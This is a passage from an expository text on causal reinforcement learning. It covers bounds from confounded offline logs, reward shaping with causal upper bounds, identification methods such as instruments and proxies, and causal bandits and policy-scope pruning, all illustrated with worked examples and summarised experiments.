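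No analysis of these logs can narrow this interval without further assumptions, because both ends are consistent with the logs. If the reward were always 1 regardless of the coin, the logs would look the same and each action would be worth 1.

Logs from a second decision-maker can narrow the interval. Suppose another person sees the coin and always picks the action that does not match it. All their rewards are 0, so their logs give the interval [0, 0.5]. If both people faced the same environment, the value must lie in both intervals, so it must be 0.5.

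### From one decision to many

A confounded MDP extends the coin example to a sequence of decisions. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, define it by three equations. At every step $t$, nature draws a hidden variable $U_t$, and then

$$A_t = \beta_t(S_t, U_t), \qquad R_t = r_t(S_t, A_t, U_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = \tau_t(S_t, A_t, U_t).$$

The first equation is the behaviour policy. An agent that chooses its own actions replaces it with a policy $\pi_t(a \mid S_t)$, which does not depend on $U_t$. Each $U_t$ is drawn independently of the earlier ones, so the Markov property still holds. This independence is a strong assumption. It might hold for gusts of wind, but it would not hold for a patient's undiagnosed illness, which persists from one step to the next.

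For an environment with $H$ steps and no discounting, the best value satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, in which the best total from a state is the reward for the best action plus the best total from wherever it leads:

$$V^*_t(s) = \max_a \Big( \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s, do(a)] + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, do(a))\, V^*_{t+1}(s') \Big).$$

The agent cannot read either do-quantity off the logs, but it can split each of them as before. On the share $P_t(a \mid s)$ of occasions when the behaviour policy chose $a$, the logs show what happened. On the others, the reward was at most some known maximum $r_{\max}$, and the next state was at best the most valuable state there is. Putting these limits into the equation gives what Li and colleagues call the causal Bellman optimality equation:

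$$\overline V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ P_t(a \mid s)\big(\tilde R_t(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde T_t}[\overline V_{t+1}(s')]\big) + P_t(\neg a \mid s)\big(r_{\max} + \max_{s'} \overline V_{t+1}(s')\big) \Big].$$

Here $\tilde R_t$ and $\tilde T_t$ are the average reward and the next-state distribution in the logs. The algorithm sets $\overline V_{H+1}$ to 0 and works backwards from the last step. Li and colleagues prove that $\overline V_t(s)$ is never below the true $V^*_t(s)$. When there are several datasets, they compute the bound from each and keep the smallest.

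The bound is loose wherever the behaviour policy rarely chose some action. If an action occurs 1% of the time in some state, 99% of its bound comes from the best case, and the maximum over actions will usually select that action. The bound for an action that never occurs would equal the best case. Li and colleagues' algorithm skips such actions, which tightens the bound but removes the guarantee that it holds. If the best action is missing from all the logs, the computed value could be too low.

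### Turning the bound into a shaping reward

Li and colleagues use the bound $\overline V$ as the potential in potential-based reward shaping, so a poor bound can slow the agent's learning but does not change which policy is best.

Their first example is a robot that learns to cross a hallway with small or big steps. When it is unstable, the size of step it needs to recover its balance is a hidden coin toss. One demonstrator always takes the right step and another always takes the wrong one. The table shows the values that Li and colleagues report for the start of the hallway, and the bonus that each would give the robot for becoming stable:

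| Source of the potential | Value when unstable | Value when stable | Bonus for becoming stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True best policy | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Logs of the competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Logs of the incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Causal upper bound | 9.0 | 9.5 | +0.5 |

The causal bound is 4 points too high in both states, but the bonus depends only on the difference between the two bounds, which is correct. The theorem does not guarantee a correct difference. Bounds of 9.5 and 9.0 would also be valid, but they would discourage the robot from becoming stable.

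The theory requires the potential $\phi(s)$ to be an upper bound on the optimal value $V^*(s)$, not just a good estimate, because of how the agent explores. The agent uses a version of Q-UCB, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has seldom tried, and all its estimates start at 0. Shaping lowers the best total reward available from a state by that state's potential, to $V^*(s) - \phi(s)$. When $\phi(s)$ is an upper bound, this difference is at most 0, so the starting estimates are optimistic and the agent keeps trying actions until it has enough data to tell that they are bad. If the potential is too low, the agent could start out underrating the best action.

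Li and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of order

$$\sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{H^5 \log(SAT)}{\Delta(s,a)} \;+ \sum_{(s,a) \notin \mathcal{C}} \frac{H^6 \log(SAT)}{\Delta(s,a)},$$

where $S$ and $A$ now stand for the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $\Delta(s,a)$ is the smallest loss from choosing $a$ instead of the best action in $s$. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the state-action pairs that the potential helps to rule out early. Ordinary Q-UCB has $H^6$ for every pair. With 20 steps per episode, the guarantee is therefore about 20 times better for pairs in $\mathcal{C}$, ignoring constants, and no better for the rest.

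The experiments used small, windy grid worlds with rewards of −0.1 for each step, 0.2 for a coin and −1 for touching lava. The demonstrators could observe the wind, but the learner could not. In two of the four worlds, one demonstrator took a safe route around the lava, and another took a risky route but moved only when the air was still. The logs omitted the wind, so the risky route looked safe. Agents that used the logged values as potentials kept trying it and learned slowly, while the agent with the causal bound found the safe route efficiently. The third world also had lava, and two of its three coins were traps for an agent that could not observe the wind. Only the agent with the causal bound learned the right policy there efficiently. In the fourth world, which had no lava, all the shaped agents did about equally well.

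Q-UCB without shaping did badly in every test, but this is only weak evidence that the bound is useful. The original algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues point out that its initial estimates are far too optimistic when rewards are negative.

### Robots with missing sensors

Grid worlds have few enough states to list. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, extend the method to simulated robots, whose states and actions are continuous. They first add a discount factor, so that the equation works for tasks without a fixed end:

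$$\overline V(s) = \max_a \Big[ P(a \mid s)\big(\tilde R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde T}[\overline V(s')]\big) + P(\neg a \mid s)\big(r_{\max} + \gamma \max_{s'} \overline V(s')\big) \Big].$$

Each application of the right-hand side multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate solutions by at most $\gamma$, which is below 1. Repeating the calculation therefore converges to the same solution from any starting point. Juliani and colleagues prove that this solution is an upper bound if every action has some chance of occurring in every state.

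A neural network cannot compute this equation exactly. Any particular continuous action has probability zero, and nobody can search every state for the best one. Juliani and colleagues therefore make several substitutions:

- the density of a fitted bell curve for the probability of an action
- an average over logged actions for the maximum over all actions, on the assumption that the demonstrator was competent
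- a nearby state that another action might have reached for the best state anywhere
- the highest reward in the dataset for the highest possible reward.

Some of these substitutions can lower the result, so the guarantee for the exact equation does not carry over to the network.

The tests covered six tasks. Four were MuJoCo robots that hop, run or walk, and two had a robotic hand open a door or move a ball. The demonstrators had every sensor, and the learner lacked one or more, for a total of 18 settings. Each task came with roughly two to four million recorded steps. The learning algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions. The comparison included SAC without shaping, SAC with two potentials learned from the logs by methods that ignore confounding (CQL and T-REX), and a recurrent version of SAC, which has a memory. The scores below are relative to SAC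 without shaping:

| Method | Mean | Median | Mean of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without shaping | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CQL potential | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| T-REX potential | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Recurrent SAC | 1.93 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Causal potential | 1.29 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The causal potential did better than no shaping in 15 of the 18 settings, though in three of these by less than 1%. One setting raises its mean considerably. On the one-legged Hopper with four velocity sensors missing, the causal potential raised the score from 372 to 1,442, and without that setting the mean would be 1.14. The best result for a single missing sensor was also on Hopper, where it raised the score from 1,450 to 2,762 with the thigh angle missing. Many of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On the door task, for example, the scores were 1,725 and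 1,472, each with a standard deviation of almost 1,400.

Recurrent SAC, which used no logged data, beat the causal potential in six settings. On HalfCheetah without the angle of the front tip, it scored 7,957, compared with 2,055 for the causal potential. On Hopper without the four velocity sensors, it scored 3,468, about as much as SAC with every sensor. An agent that remembers its last few positions can work out its velocity. But recurrent SAC failed on several harder tasks, including all those with the four-legged Ant.

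The tests also depart from the theory, which assumes that the hidden variable is drawn anew at every step. The tests hide joint angles or velocities, which carry over from one step to the next. The learner's observations are therefore not a Markov state, and part of its difficulty comes from a lack of memory rather than from confounded logs.

Juliani and colleagues found that, on Hopper, the causal potential helped most when the missing sensor was strongly related to later rewards. This held only up to a point, since SAC scored about 300 with or without the potential when the torso angle and all three joint angles were missing.

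### When the agent cannot experiment

An upper bound is useful for an agent that will go on to test its guesses. An agent that must act on the logs alone needs a lower bound, because the policy with the best guaranteed value is the safest choice. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives one by replacing each best case with the worst case:

$$\underline Q(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\Big(\tilde R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} \underline Q(s',a')\Big) + P(\neg a \mid s)\Big(r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'} \max_{a'} \underline Q(s',a')\Big).$$

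If someone plays the coin game $H$ times without discounting, the logs suggest a total reward of $H$. The upper bound is also $H$, which doesn't help, but the lower bound equals the true total, $H/2$. With a different hidden mechanism, the true total could equal the upper bound instead.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the lower bound to robots that learn from camera images. The expert who produced the data saw the exact positions of objects, but the learner sees only blurry pictures. The method trains several Q-networks on the same data, and a classifier $D$ that estimates how likely it is that an action came from the expert. The value of an action is then

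$$D \times \text{average of the networks} + (1-D) \times \text{lowest of the networks}.$$

If the average is 10 and the lowest estimate is 4, an action with $D = 0.9$ is worth 9.4 and one with $D = 0.2$ is worth 5.2. Li and colleagues report that the algorithm's average success rate was about 20% higher with the correction than without it. After further training online, the method was the first to succeed every time on one of the puzzle tasks.

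The lowest estimate from several networks is a rough substitute for the worst case. In the coin game, every network trained in the ordinary way on the logs would learn that each action is worth 1, so the lowest estimate would be 1. The networks' estimates differ where data is scarce, which is not necessarily where hidden causes matter.

### Assumptions that give a single answer

An analyst who assumes very little can obtain only bounds. Stronger assumptions can narrow the bounds or even give a single number. One such assumption limits how strongly the hidden variable can influence the decision-maker. Suppose an action occurs half the time with an average reward of 0.5, so its no-assumption bound is [0.25, 0.75]. If the hidden variable can at most double or halve the odds of the action, the bound shrinks to [0.375, 0.625].

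Assuming a limit on the hidden variable's influence can also give badly wrong results. In the coin game, the hidden variable completely determines the action. An analyst who assumed any finite limit on its influence, however large, would conclude that both actions sometimes occur whichever way the coin lands. Since every logged reward is 1, the bound would then shrink to the single value 1, which is twice the true value.

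Another example illustrates four other methods. A human coach sends prompts to the users of a walking app. Users are well rested on half of all days. The coach can tell when they are, and sends a prompt on 80% of rested days and 20% of other days. A prompt raises the chance of a walk from 25% to 75%, and a walk adds 1 point to motivation, so the true effect of a prompt is 0.5 points. Being rested also adds 1 point. The app does not record rest. In its logs, average motivation is 1.55 with a prompt and 0.45 without, a difference of 1.1.

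**Observed confounders.** The simplest remedy is to record the common cause. If $C$ stands for the recorded causes, the condition is

$$R(a) \perp A \mid S, C,$$

which means that, among cases with the same state and the same $C$, the choice of action carries no information about how well that action would have worked. The analyst then compares cases with the same $C$ and weights each value of $C$ by how often it occurs in that state.

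When the records include rest, the difference is 0.5 on both rested days and other days, which is the correct answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that using rewards and transitions adjusted in this way in the Bellman equation gives a consistent estimate of a policy's value. Value iteration with these adjusted quantities is called deconfounded value iteration.

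If another common cause is missing from $C$, some bias remains. The method also requires positivity, which fails in the coin game. Recording the coin would not help there, because the logs contain no case in which the action and the coin differ.

**Front-door mediators.** If nobody recorded rest, the analyst may be able to use the walks. Front-door adjustment, which da Costa Cunha and colleagues list among the main ways to identify a causal Bellman equation, needs a mediator $M$ that carries the whole effect of the action. The hidden variable may affect both the action and the reward, but it must not affect the mediator except through the action:

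$$M(a) \perp A \mid S, \qquad R(m) \perp M \mid S, A, \qquad \text{and no effect of } A \text{ on } R \text{ except through } M.$$

The formula first estimates how the action changes the mediator, and then how the mediator changes the reward among cases with the same action:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, do(a)] = \sum_m P(m \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} P(a' \mid s)\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a', m].$$

With or without a prompt, motivation is 1 point higher on days when the user walked. A prompt makes a walk 50 percentage points more likely, so it raises motivation by 0.5 points on average. This method does not need surrogacy, which fails here because a prompt is a sign that the user was rested. But if prompts also annoyed people enough to directly lower their motivation by 0.5 points, the true effect would be zero and the method would still give 0.5. The method would also give a wrong answer if rested people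 walked more.

**Instruments.** An instrument $Z$ is a variable that changes the action but is otherwise unrelated to the reward. Suppose the app reminds the coach about prompts on randomly chosen days. The conditions are

$$Z \perp U \mid S, \qquad R \perp Z \mid S, A, U,$$

and that $Z$ really does affect the action. If reminders raise the share of days with a prompt from 30% to 70%, average motivation rises from 0.9 to 1.1. Dividing the second change by the first gives $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$.

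If reminded coaches are also friendlier, and this alone adds 0.1 to motivation, the estimate becomes $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$. The error is larger when the reminder has less effect on prompts, because the divisor is smaller. Even a valid instrument gives the effect for everyone only if the effect is the same for everyone or a similar assumption holds. Otherwise, the estimate applies at most to the days on which a reminder changed what the coach did.

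**Proxies.** Sometimes the hidden variable has left traces. Suppose a sleep tracker $W$ and a questionnaire $Z$ each show correctly 80% of the time whether the user is rested. Adjusting for the tracker as if it were perfect lowers the estimated effect only from 1.1 to 0.94. Proximal learning uses both measurements to correct for their errors. It requires

$$W \perp (A, Z) \mid S, U \qquad \text{and} \qquad R \perp Z \mid S, A, U.$$

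The tracker may not react to the prompt, for instance, and the questionnaire may not itself affect motivation. Leaving out the state, the analyst looks for a score $h(w,a)$ for each tracker reading that solves

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid z, a] = \sum_w h(w,a)\, P(w \mid z, a) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The two questionnaire answers give two equations for the two unknown scores. For days with a prompt, the scores are about 2.08 if the tracker shows a rested user and 0.42 if it does not. Each reading occurs on half of all days, so the average under do(prompt) is 1.25. The same calculation without a prompt gives 0.75, a difference of 0.5.

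If either measurement were unrelated to rest, the equations would not have a unique solution. If the relation is weak, small errors in the data become large errors in the scores. With a tracker that is right 60% of the time, the gap between the scores grows from 1.67 to 5. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses proximal learning to recover the reward term of the Bellman equation when the decision-maker in the logged data knew a context that the planner cannot see.

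In an MDP, the conditions for any of these methods must hold at every step, for both the reward and the next state. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues note that an analyst can combine methods, for example by adjusting for the recorded confounders and using proxies for the rest. All the methods rely on at least one assumption about the hidden variable $U$ or about unobserved rewards. Data can sometimes contradict such an assumption but cannot confirm it, so the analyst has to know how the decision-maker worked.

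### What online data adds

Bounds without such assumptions are safe, but often too wide to act on. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the width of the bound for an action is the probability that the decision-maker chose a different action. With ten equally common actions, each bound covers 90% of the range. For decisions made over several steps, *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) proves that different confounded MDPs can produce identical logs. It also proves that without a limit on the hidden variable's influence, the worst-case error in a policy's estimated value is at least proportional to the number of steps. This holds even if the hidden variable affects the transitions but not the rewards.

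No-assumption bounds from a single set of logs can never prove that one action is better than another in the same situation. The upper bound for action $a$ is at least $1 - P(a)$, because the best case assumes the maximum reward of 1 whenever somebody chose a different action. The lower bound for another action $a'$ is at most $P(a')$, which cannot exceed $1 - P(a)$, so the two intervals always overlap or touch.

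A little experimentation can change this. Suppose a decision-maker chose action 1 on 90% of occasions, with an average reward of 0.8, and action 2 on the other 10%, with an average of 0.9. The bounds are [0.72, 0.82] for action 1 and [0.09, 0.99] for action 2. An agent that can experiment should start with action 2. If its average is above 0.82, action 2 is better, and if it is below 0.72, action 1 is better. The agent needs to test action 1 as well only if the average for action 2 falls between those values.

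Bareinboim and colleagues call this combination causal offline-to-online learning. Treating the logs as the agent's own experience instead can be worse than having no logs. In the coin game, an agent that starts with 1,000 logged rewards for an action and then tries the action 1,000 times will estimate the action's value at about 0.75. Without the logs, its estimate would be within about 0.03 of the true value.

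## Which actions and observations can a policy leave out?

An agent that can set each of ten yes-or-no variables, or leave it alone, has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible actions. A health trial with a few hundred decisions could not try them all. If the agent can also choose what to observe before it acts, there are far more possible policies. A causal graph can let the agent learn about many actions from a single trial, and it can show that some actions and observations are never worth trying.

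### Learning about one action from another

In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and sees only the reward. *Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) adds a known causal graph and lets the agent observe the other variables after each action. In the paper's example, a farmer's crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. She can control at most one of these per season and wants to find the best single intervention.

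With $N$ such factors, each either high or low, the farmer has $2N$ interventions to compare. An ordinary bandit algorithm tests each one separately. But if the factors vary independently and share no hidden cause with the crop, she learns as much about irrigation from a season that happens to be wet as from one in which she irrigates. One season without any intervention therefore provides data on $N$ interventions at once. The causal algorithm only observes for half of its $T$ seasons, then uses the other half to test interventions that set a factor to a value it rarely takes by itself.

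Let $m$ measure how many of these rare values there are. It ranges from 2, when every factor is a fair coin toss, to $N$, when no factor ever varies. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the expected loss from the farmer's final choice is of order $\sqrt{m/T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Without the graph, it is at least of order $\sqrt{N/T}$ in the worst case. With 50 factors and $m = 2$, using the graph takes about 96% fewer seasons to reach the same loss. In simulations the advantage disappeared as $m$ approached $N$, because the causal algorithm doesn't use rewards to choose what to try next, while the standard one drops actions that are doing badly.

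*Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge* (Lu, Meisami and colleagues, 2019) measures regret in the usual way, as the total reward lost while learning. Suppose a walking app can choose among 100 wordings for a prompt, the wording affects motivation only through whether the user walks, and nothing else, such as stress, affects both walking and motivation. Average motivation with a walk is then the same for every wording, and so is average motivation without one. If the app already knows how often each wording gets people to walk, it has only these two averages to learn. If they are 4 and 1, the app can calculate that a wording that gets 60% of people to walk gives an average motivation of $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 1 = 2.8$, even if it has never sent that wording.

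In general, let $z$ stand for the values of the reward's direct causes, which are called its parents. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid do(a)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[R \mid z]\, P(z \mid do(a)).$$

The algorithm keeps an estimate of the reward for each $z$, raises it for values it has seldom seen, and uses the formula to score every action. If there are $N$ variables with $k$ values each, and $n$ of them are parents of the reward, the regret bounds are of order

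$$\sqrt{(k+1)^N\, T} \ \text{ without the graph}, \qquad \sqrt{k^n\, T} \ \text{ with it}.$$

For ten binary variables and three parents, the square root of the number of things to learn falls from 243 to 2.8. Lu and colleagues also show that UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, has nearly the larger regret in some problems. In their simulations, the causal algorithms had about a third of UCB's regret after a few hundred rounds. However, the graph does not always help. Five parents with three values each have 243 combinations, so an app with 100 wordings would get a better guarantee by treating each wording separately.

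The agent must know $P(z \mid do(a))$ for every action before it starts, which is a demanding assumption. Lattimore and colleagues assume the same for general graphs and call it somewhat limiting. They suggest estimating these probabilities from earlier experiments that measured the same variables but a different outcome.

### When more control means less reward

The formula also requires that no hidden variable affects both the reward and its parents. Suppose a hospital system sends a nurse an instruction $Z$, which is 0 or 1. The nurse looks at the patient's condition $U$, which the system cannot see, and picks drug $X$. The patient recovers if $Y = 1$. The condition is a fair coin toss, and

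$$X = Z \text{ xor } U, \qquad Y = X \text{ xor } U,$$

where "xor" gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Y = Z$, so every patient recovers under do($Z=1$). If the system picks the drug itself, only half recover, whichever drug it picks. The nurse's choice depends on the patient's condition, and the system loses that information when it overrides the nurse. Setting the instruction as well does not help, because the nurse no longer acts on it. A system that always controlled every variable it could would therefore never achieve a recovery rate above 0.5.

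The formula for sharing data between actions also fails in this example. The same drug cures every patient when $Z = 1$ and none when $Z = 0$, so it has no single average reward to carry over from one instruction to the other.

Lee and Bareinboim's "Structural Causal Bandits: Where to Intervene?" (2018) showed how to use the graph to find which sets of variables are worth setting. A set is minimal if no smaller subset of it always gives the same expected reward. The set $\{Z, X\}$ is not minimal, because setting $X$ alone always gives the same expected reward. A minimal set is possibly optimal if it is strictly better than every other minimal set in at least one model that fits the graph.

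Doing nothing fails this second test. The instruction $Z$ shares no hidden causes with recovery, so the recovery rate without intervention is a weighted average of the rates under do($Z=0$) and do($Z=1$). Setting $Z$ to the better value therefore does at least as well as doing nothing. Setting $X$ is a bad idea in this hospital, but it passes the test because the same graph also fits a hospital where the nurse picks drugs badly.

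| Interventions considered | Sets of variables | Number of arms |
|---|---|---|
| All | nothing, $Z$, $X$, both | 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 |
| Minimal sets | nothing, $Z$, $X$ | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
| Possibly optimal sets | $Z$, $X$ | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The reduction can be much greater in larger graphs, especially without hidden common causes. Every intervention then produces some mixture of values for the reward's parents, and the best single combination is at least as good as any mixture. If the agent can set all the parents, it needs to consider only interventions on exactly those variables. With ten binary variables, three of them parents, that leaves 8 of 59,049 arms.

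### Choosing what to observe

A bandit arm sets variables to constants, but most policies respond to what they observe. *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2020) extends the analysis to policy scopes. A scope lists the variables a policy sets and what it may observe when setting each one.

In their main example, the agent can observe $C$ and can set $X_1$, $X_2$ or both. Left alone, the variables follow these rules:

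- $C$ is a fair coin toss.
- $X_1$ is a copy of $C$ that is wrong 20% of the time.
- $X_2 = U \text{ xor } X_1 \text{ xor } C$, where $U$ is a second, hidden coin toss.
- The reward is 1 if $C = 1$ or $X_2 = U$, and otherwise 0.

$X_1$ is like a message to a colleague who knows $U$ and then chooses $X_2$. The colleague chooses correctly as long as the message matches $C$.

| What the agent sets after observing $C$ | Best average reward |
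|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.75 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.75 |
| $X_1$ only | 1 |

A standard contextual bandit algorithm would set both variables and end up with less reward than if it had done nothing. More data would not help, because the best policy is outside the set the algorithm searches.

This example has 15 possible scopes, which together contain 189 deterministic policies. Lee and Bareinboim show that only two scopes are both free of redundancy and possibly optimal: setting $X_1$ after observing $C$, and setting $X_2$ after observing $C$. Each of these scopes contains four policies.

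To find redundant parts of a scope, one redraws the graph with the policy's own arrows, which run from each observation to the action that uses it. Lee and Bareinboim prove that nothing is redundant exactly when two conditions hold:

1. Every action has a directed path to the reward.
2. If one deletes an action from the graph, none of its observations is d-separated from the reward by its other observations.

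The second condition concerns whether an observation still provides information about the reward once the agent has seen the rest. For example, a prompting policy that observes today's weather usually doesn't need yesterday's forecast.

An agent that needs only a best policy can often leave out more. There is always a deterministic best policy, so if $X_1$ depends only on $C$, a rule for $X_2$ that observes $C$ doesn't also need to observe $X_1$. Similarly, suppose two actions both respond to a coin toss that has no other effect on the reward. The average reward for one side of the coin must be at least as high as for the other, so the agent can ignore the toss and always act as if the coin had landed on that side.

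The graphical tests for these further removals are sufficient but not necessary, so they can leave a useless scope in the search, but they never remove the best scope if the graph is right. Changing what the agent can observe may change which variable it should set. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (2025) describes a case where setting one variable can beat setting another only if the agent can observe a third.

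### Pruning when the logs cannot identify an effect

One reviewer, in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (2020), asked whether the redundancy results still hold when a policy's effect is not identifiable. This happens in the example above, where a hidden variable affects both $X_2$ and the reward, so no amount of logged data determines what setting $X_2$ would do.

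The results still hold because the proofs compare the best rewards two scopes can achieve in each model that fits the graph, which doesn't require calculating an effect from logs. In the hospital example, the better instruction is at least as good as doing nothing, whatever the recovery rates are. The agent then learns the actual rates by trying the remaining options. An agent that has only logs can discard the same scopes, but it may be unable to choose among the rest.

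### Shortening a treatment plan

A dynamic treatment regime is a policy for treating a patient in stages. It has one rule per stage, and each rule can use the patient's earlier treatments and test results. Zhang and Bareinboim (2020), in *Designing Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, give a procedure called Reduce that uses the causal graph to simplify these rules before learning begins.

Their first example has a treatment $X_1$, a test result $S_1$, a second treatment $X_2$ and an outcome $Y$. Only $X_2$ directly affects the outcome. At the start, the rule for $X_2$ may use both $X_1$ and $S_1$. Reduce works backwards from the last treatment:

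1. It removes $S_1$ from the rule for $X_2$, because the outcome is independent of $S_1$ given both treatments.
2. It removes $X_1$ from the same rule, because the outcome is independent of $X_1$ given $X_2$.
3. It moves on to the rule for $X_1$, which has no inputs to remove.
4. It removes every treatment that no longer has a directed path to the outcome. $X_1$ goes, because it could influence the outcome only through the rule for $X_2$.

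If all the variables are binary, this reduces the number of deterministic policies from 32 (two choices for $X_1$ times 16 rules for $X_2$) to two.

To see why this does not lower the best achievable value, let $s$ be an observation that Reduce removes from the rule for treatment $x$, and let $h$ be the inputs that remain. The independence condition implies that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h, s, do(x)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h, do(x)].$$

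The same treatment is therefore best for every value of $s$, so a rule that ignores $s$ performs just as well. A treatment with no path to the outcome cannot change it, so a policy can leave that treatment out too. No single removal lowers the best value, so a sequence of removals doesn't either. Zhang and Bareinboim also prove that the order of removals doesn't affect the final result. They assume that the decision-maker never forgets, so before any removals, each rule can use everything that earlier rules could use.

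The graph also makes the remaining policies easier to learn. In a second example, there are two test results, and the second depends on the first treatment but not on the first test result. The agent can therefore learn

$$P(s_1, s_2 \mid do(x_1, x_2)) = P(s_1)\, P(s_2 \mid do(x_1))$$

as two small tables. If $S_1$, $X_1$ and $S_2$ have ten possible values each, an algorithm without the graph has 1,000 combinations to learn about, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{1000\,T}$, or about $32\sqrt{T}$. With the graph, the tables have 10 and 100 entries, and the bound is of order $(\sqrt{10} + \sqrt{100})\sqrt{T}$, or about $13\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhang and Bareinboim prove bounds of this form for two algorithms. One acts on the most optimistic model that fits the data so far, and the other draws a plausible model at random and acts on that.

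Both algorithms, the optimistic one and the random-draw one, were tested on simulated patients. In the lung cancer model, a physician sees a CT scan, decides whether to order a further test, and then chooses between surgery and radiotherapy. Each run had 5,500 patients, and the results are averages over 100 runs. Both algorithms learned faster than an earlier one that did not use the graph. Some versions also received bounds computed from two million simulated records with certain columns hidden. With these bounds, the optimistic algorithm found the best policy almost immediately and the random-draw algorithm found it within 500 patients. The graph-free algorithm, which had looser bounds, needed about 4,000. A model of patients with shortness of breath gave similar results. The experiments compared whole algorithms, so they do not show how much of the gain came from Reduce.

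### Comparing combinations of treatments

Sometimes the learner must also find out which treatments to use. A physician treating alcohol dependence, for example, might prescribe medication, behavioural therapy or both, depending on the patient's condition. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Policy Scopes*, developed algorithms that learn the best scope and the best policy within it at the same time.

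If the condition has ten possible values and each treatment is either given or withheld, there are $2^{10}$ policies for medication alone, $2^{10}$ for therapy alone and $2^{20}$ for the combination, or about a million in total. A bandit algorithm that treated each policy as an arm would have a regret bound of order $1{,}025\sqrt{T}$. The new algorithms split the predicted outcome of each policy into factors and estimate each factor using data from all the policies that share it. If the other variables are binary, this reduces the bound to about $40\sqrt{T}$, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithms estimate the factors by carrying out policies, so the effects do not have to be identifiable from logs.

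The first algorithm is too slow for problems of even moderate size, because it has to search through every model that fits the data. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore tested the second, which draws one such model at random each round. They used three graphs, with 100 random models per graph and 1,100 rounds per model. The algorithm beat ordinary bandit learning on all three graphs. Removing redundant scopes without sharing data helped on only one graph, because the other two had no redundant scopes.

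### Estimating relevance from data

All these guarantees require a known graph, which is rarely available for a robot with dozens of joints. Deep RL methods therefore estimate which actions matter. An early example is causal influence detection, introduced by Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius in 2021. It measures how much knowing a robot's action helps predict an object's next state, given the current situation. This measure is zero while the arm is out of reach, so training can concentrate on the moments when the arm is close enough to move the object.

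*Learning by Doing* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned causal graph to limit which actions the policy can choose. The experiments simulate a phone network of 50 devices, each with 18 types of alarm, where one alarm can trigger others. The agent has 900 actions, each of which fixes one alarm on one device. The method learns which alarms cause which, and lets the policy choose only actions that fix one of a few likely root causes. With this restriction, all three standard RL algorithms tested learned faster and cleared the alarms in fewer steps.

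The learned graph was good but not perfect. Even when the method started from a random graph, it ended up with about 83% of the true arrows, so roughly one in six was missing. Cai and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes, and they prove a bound on the value lost through errors in the graph. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\text{actions on which the two masks differ} + \text{actions that both masks allow}\big),$$

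where the masks are the lists of allowed actions under the learned graph and the true one. The second term does not vanish when the learned graph is correct. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and both masks allow a single action, the bound is already 100, but no two policies can differ by more than 10. The bound also compares the policy with one that uses the true graph's mask, which may itself exclude the best action.

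*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) weights actions instead of removing them. Its method, CIP, fits a linear causal model to recorded data to estimate how strongly each state variable and each part of the action affects the reward. It treats state variables whose estimated effect is below a threshold as irrelevant, and creates extra training data by swapping their values between recorded steps. It also encourages the agent to explore the parts of the action with large weights and to prefer actions with predictable consequences.

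CIP did well in tests on 39 tasks, although each experiment had only four runs. Within 700,000 steps, it learned to open a door almost every time with a simulated robotic hand, while the three other methods made no significant progress. It had the best or joint best average score on six of eight locomotion tasks. On HalfCheetah it scored 12,594, compared with 10,888 for SAC. Without the exploration term its score fell to 10,986, but without the swapped data it fell only to 12,225, so most of the gain on this task came from exploration.

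Reduce preserves the best value in every model that fits the graph. Discarding actions based on estimated relevance cannot guarantee this, partly because data are finite. In the earlier example, the prompt had a small effect on a noisy motivation score, and 3,900 observations per action gave an 80% chance of detecting that effect. An app that discarded every action without a detected effect would therefore discard this useful prompt one time in five.

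More data would not fix the other problems. A linear model can miss an effect that depends on the situation. If the reward is 1 whenever a yes-or-no action matches a coin toss that the agent can see, the action has a linear weight of zero, although it determines whether the agent succeeds. CIP also measures effects on the reward at the same step, so it can miss variables that matter later. If an agent gets its reward when a door opens, holding the key may have no direct effect on the reward. CIP could then swap the values of that variable between recorded steps and produce data in which the door opens without a key.

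### How one missing arrow can remove the best action

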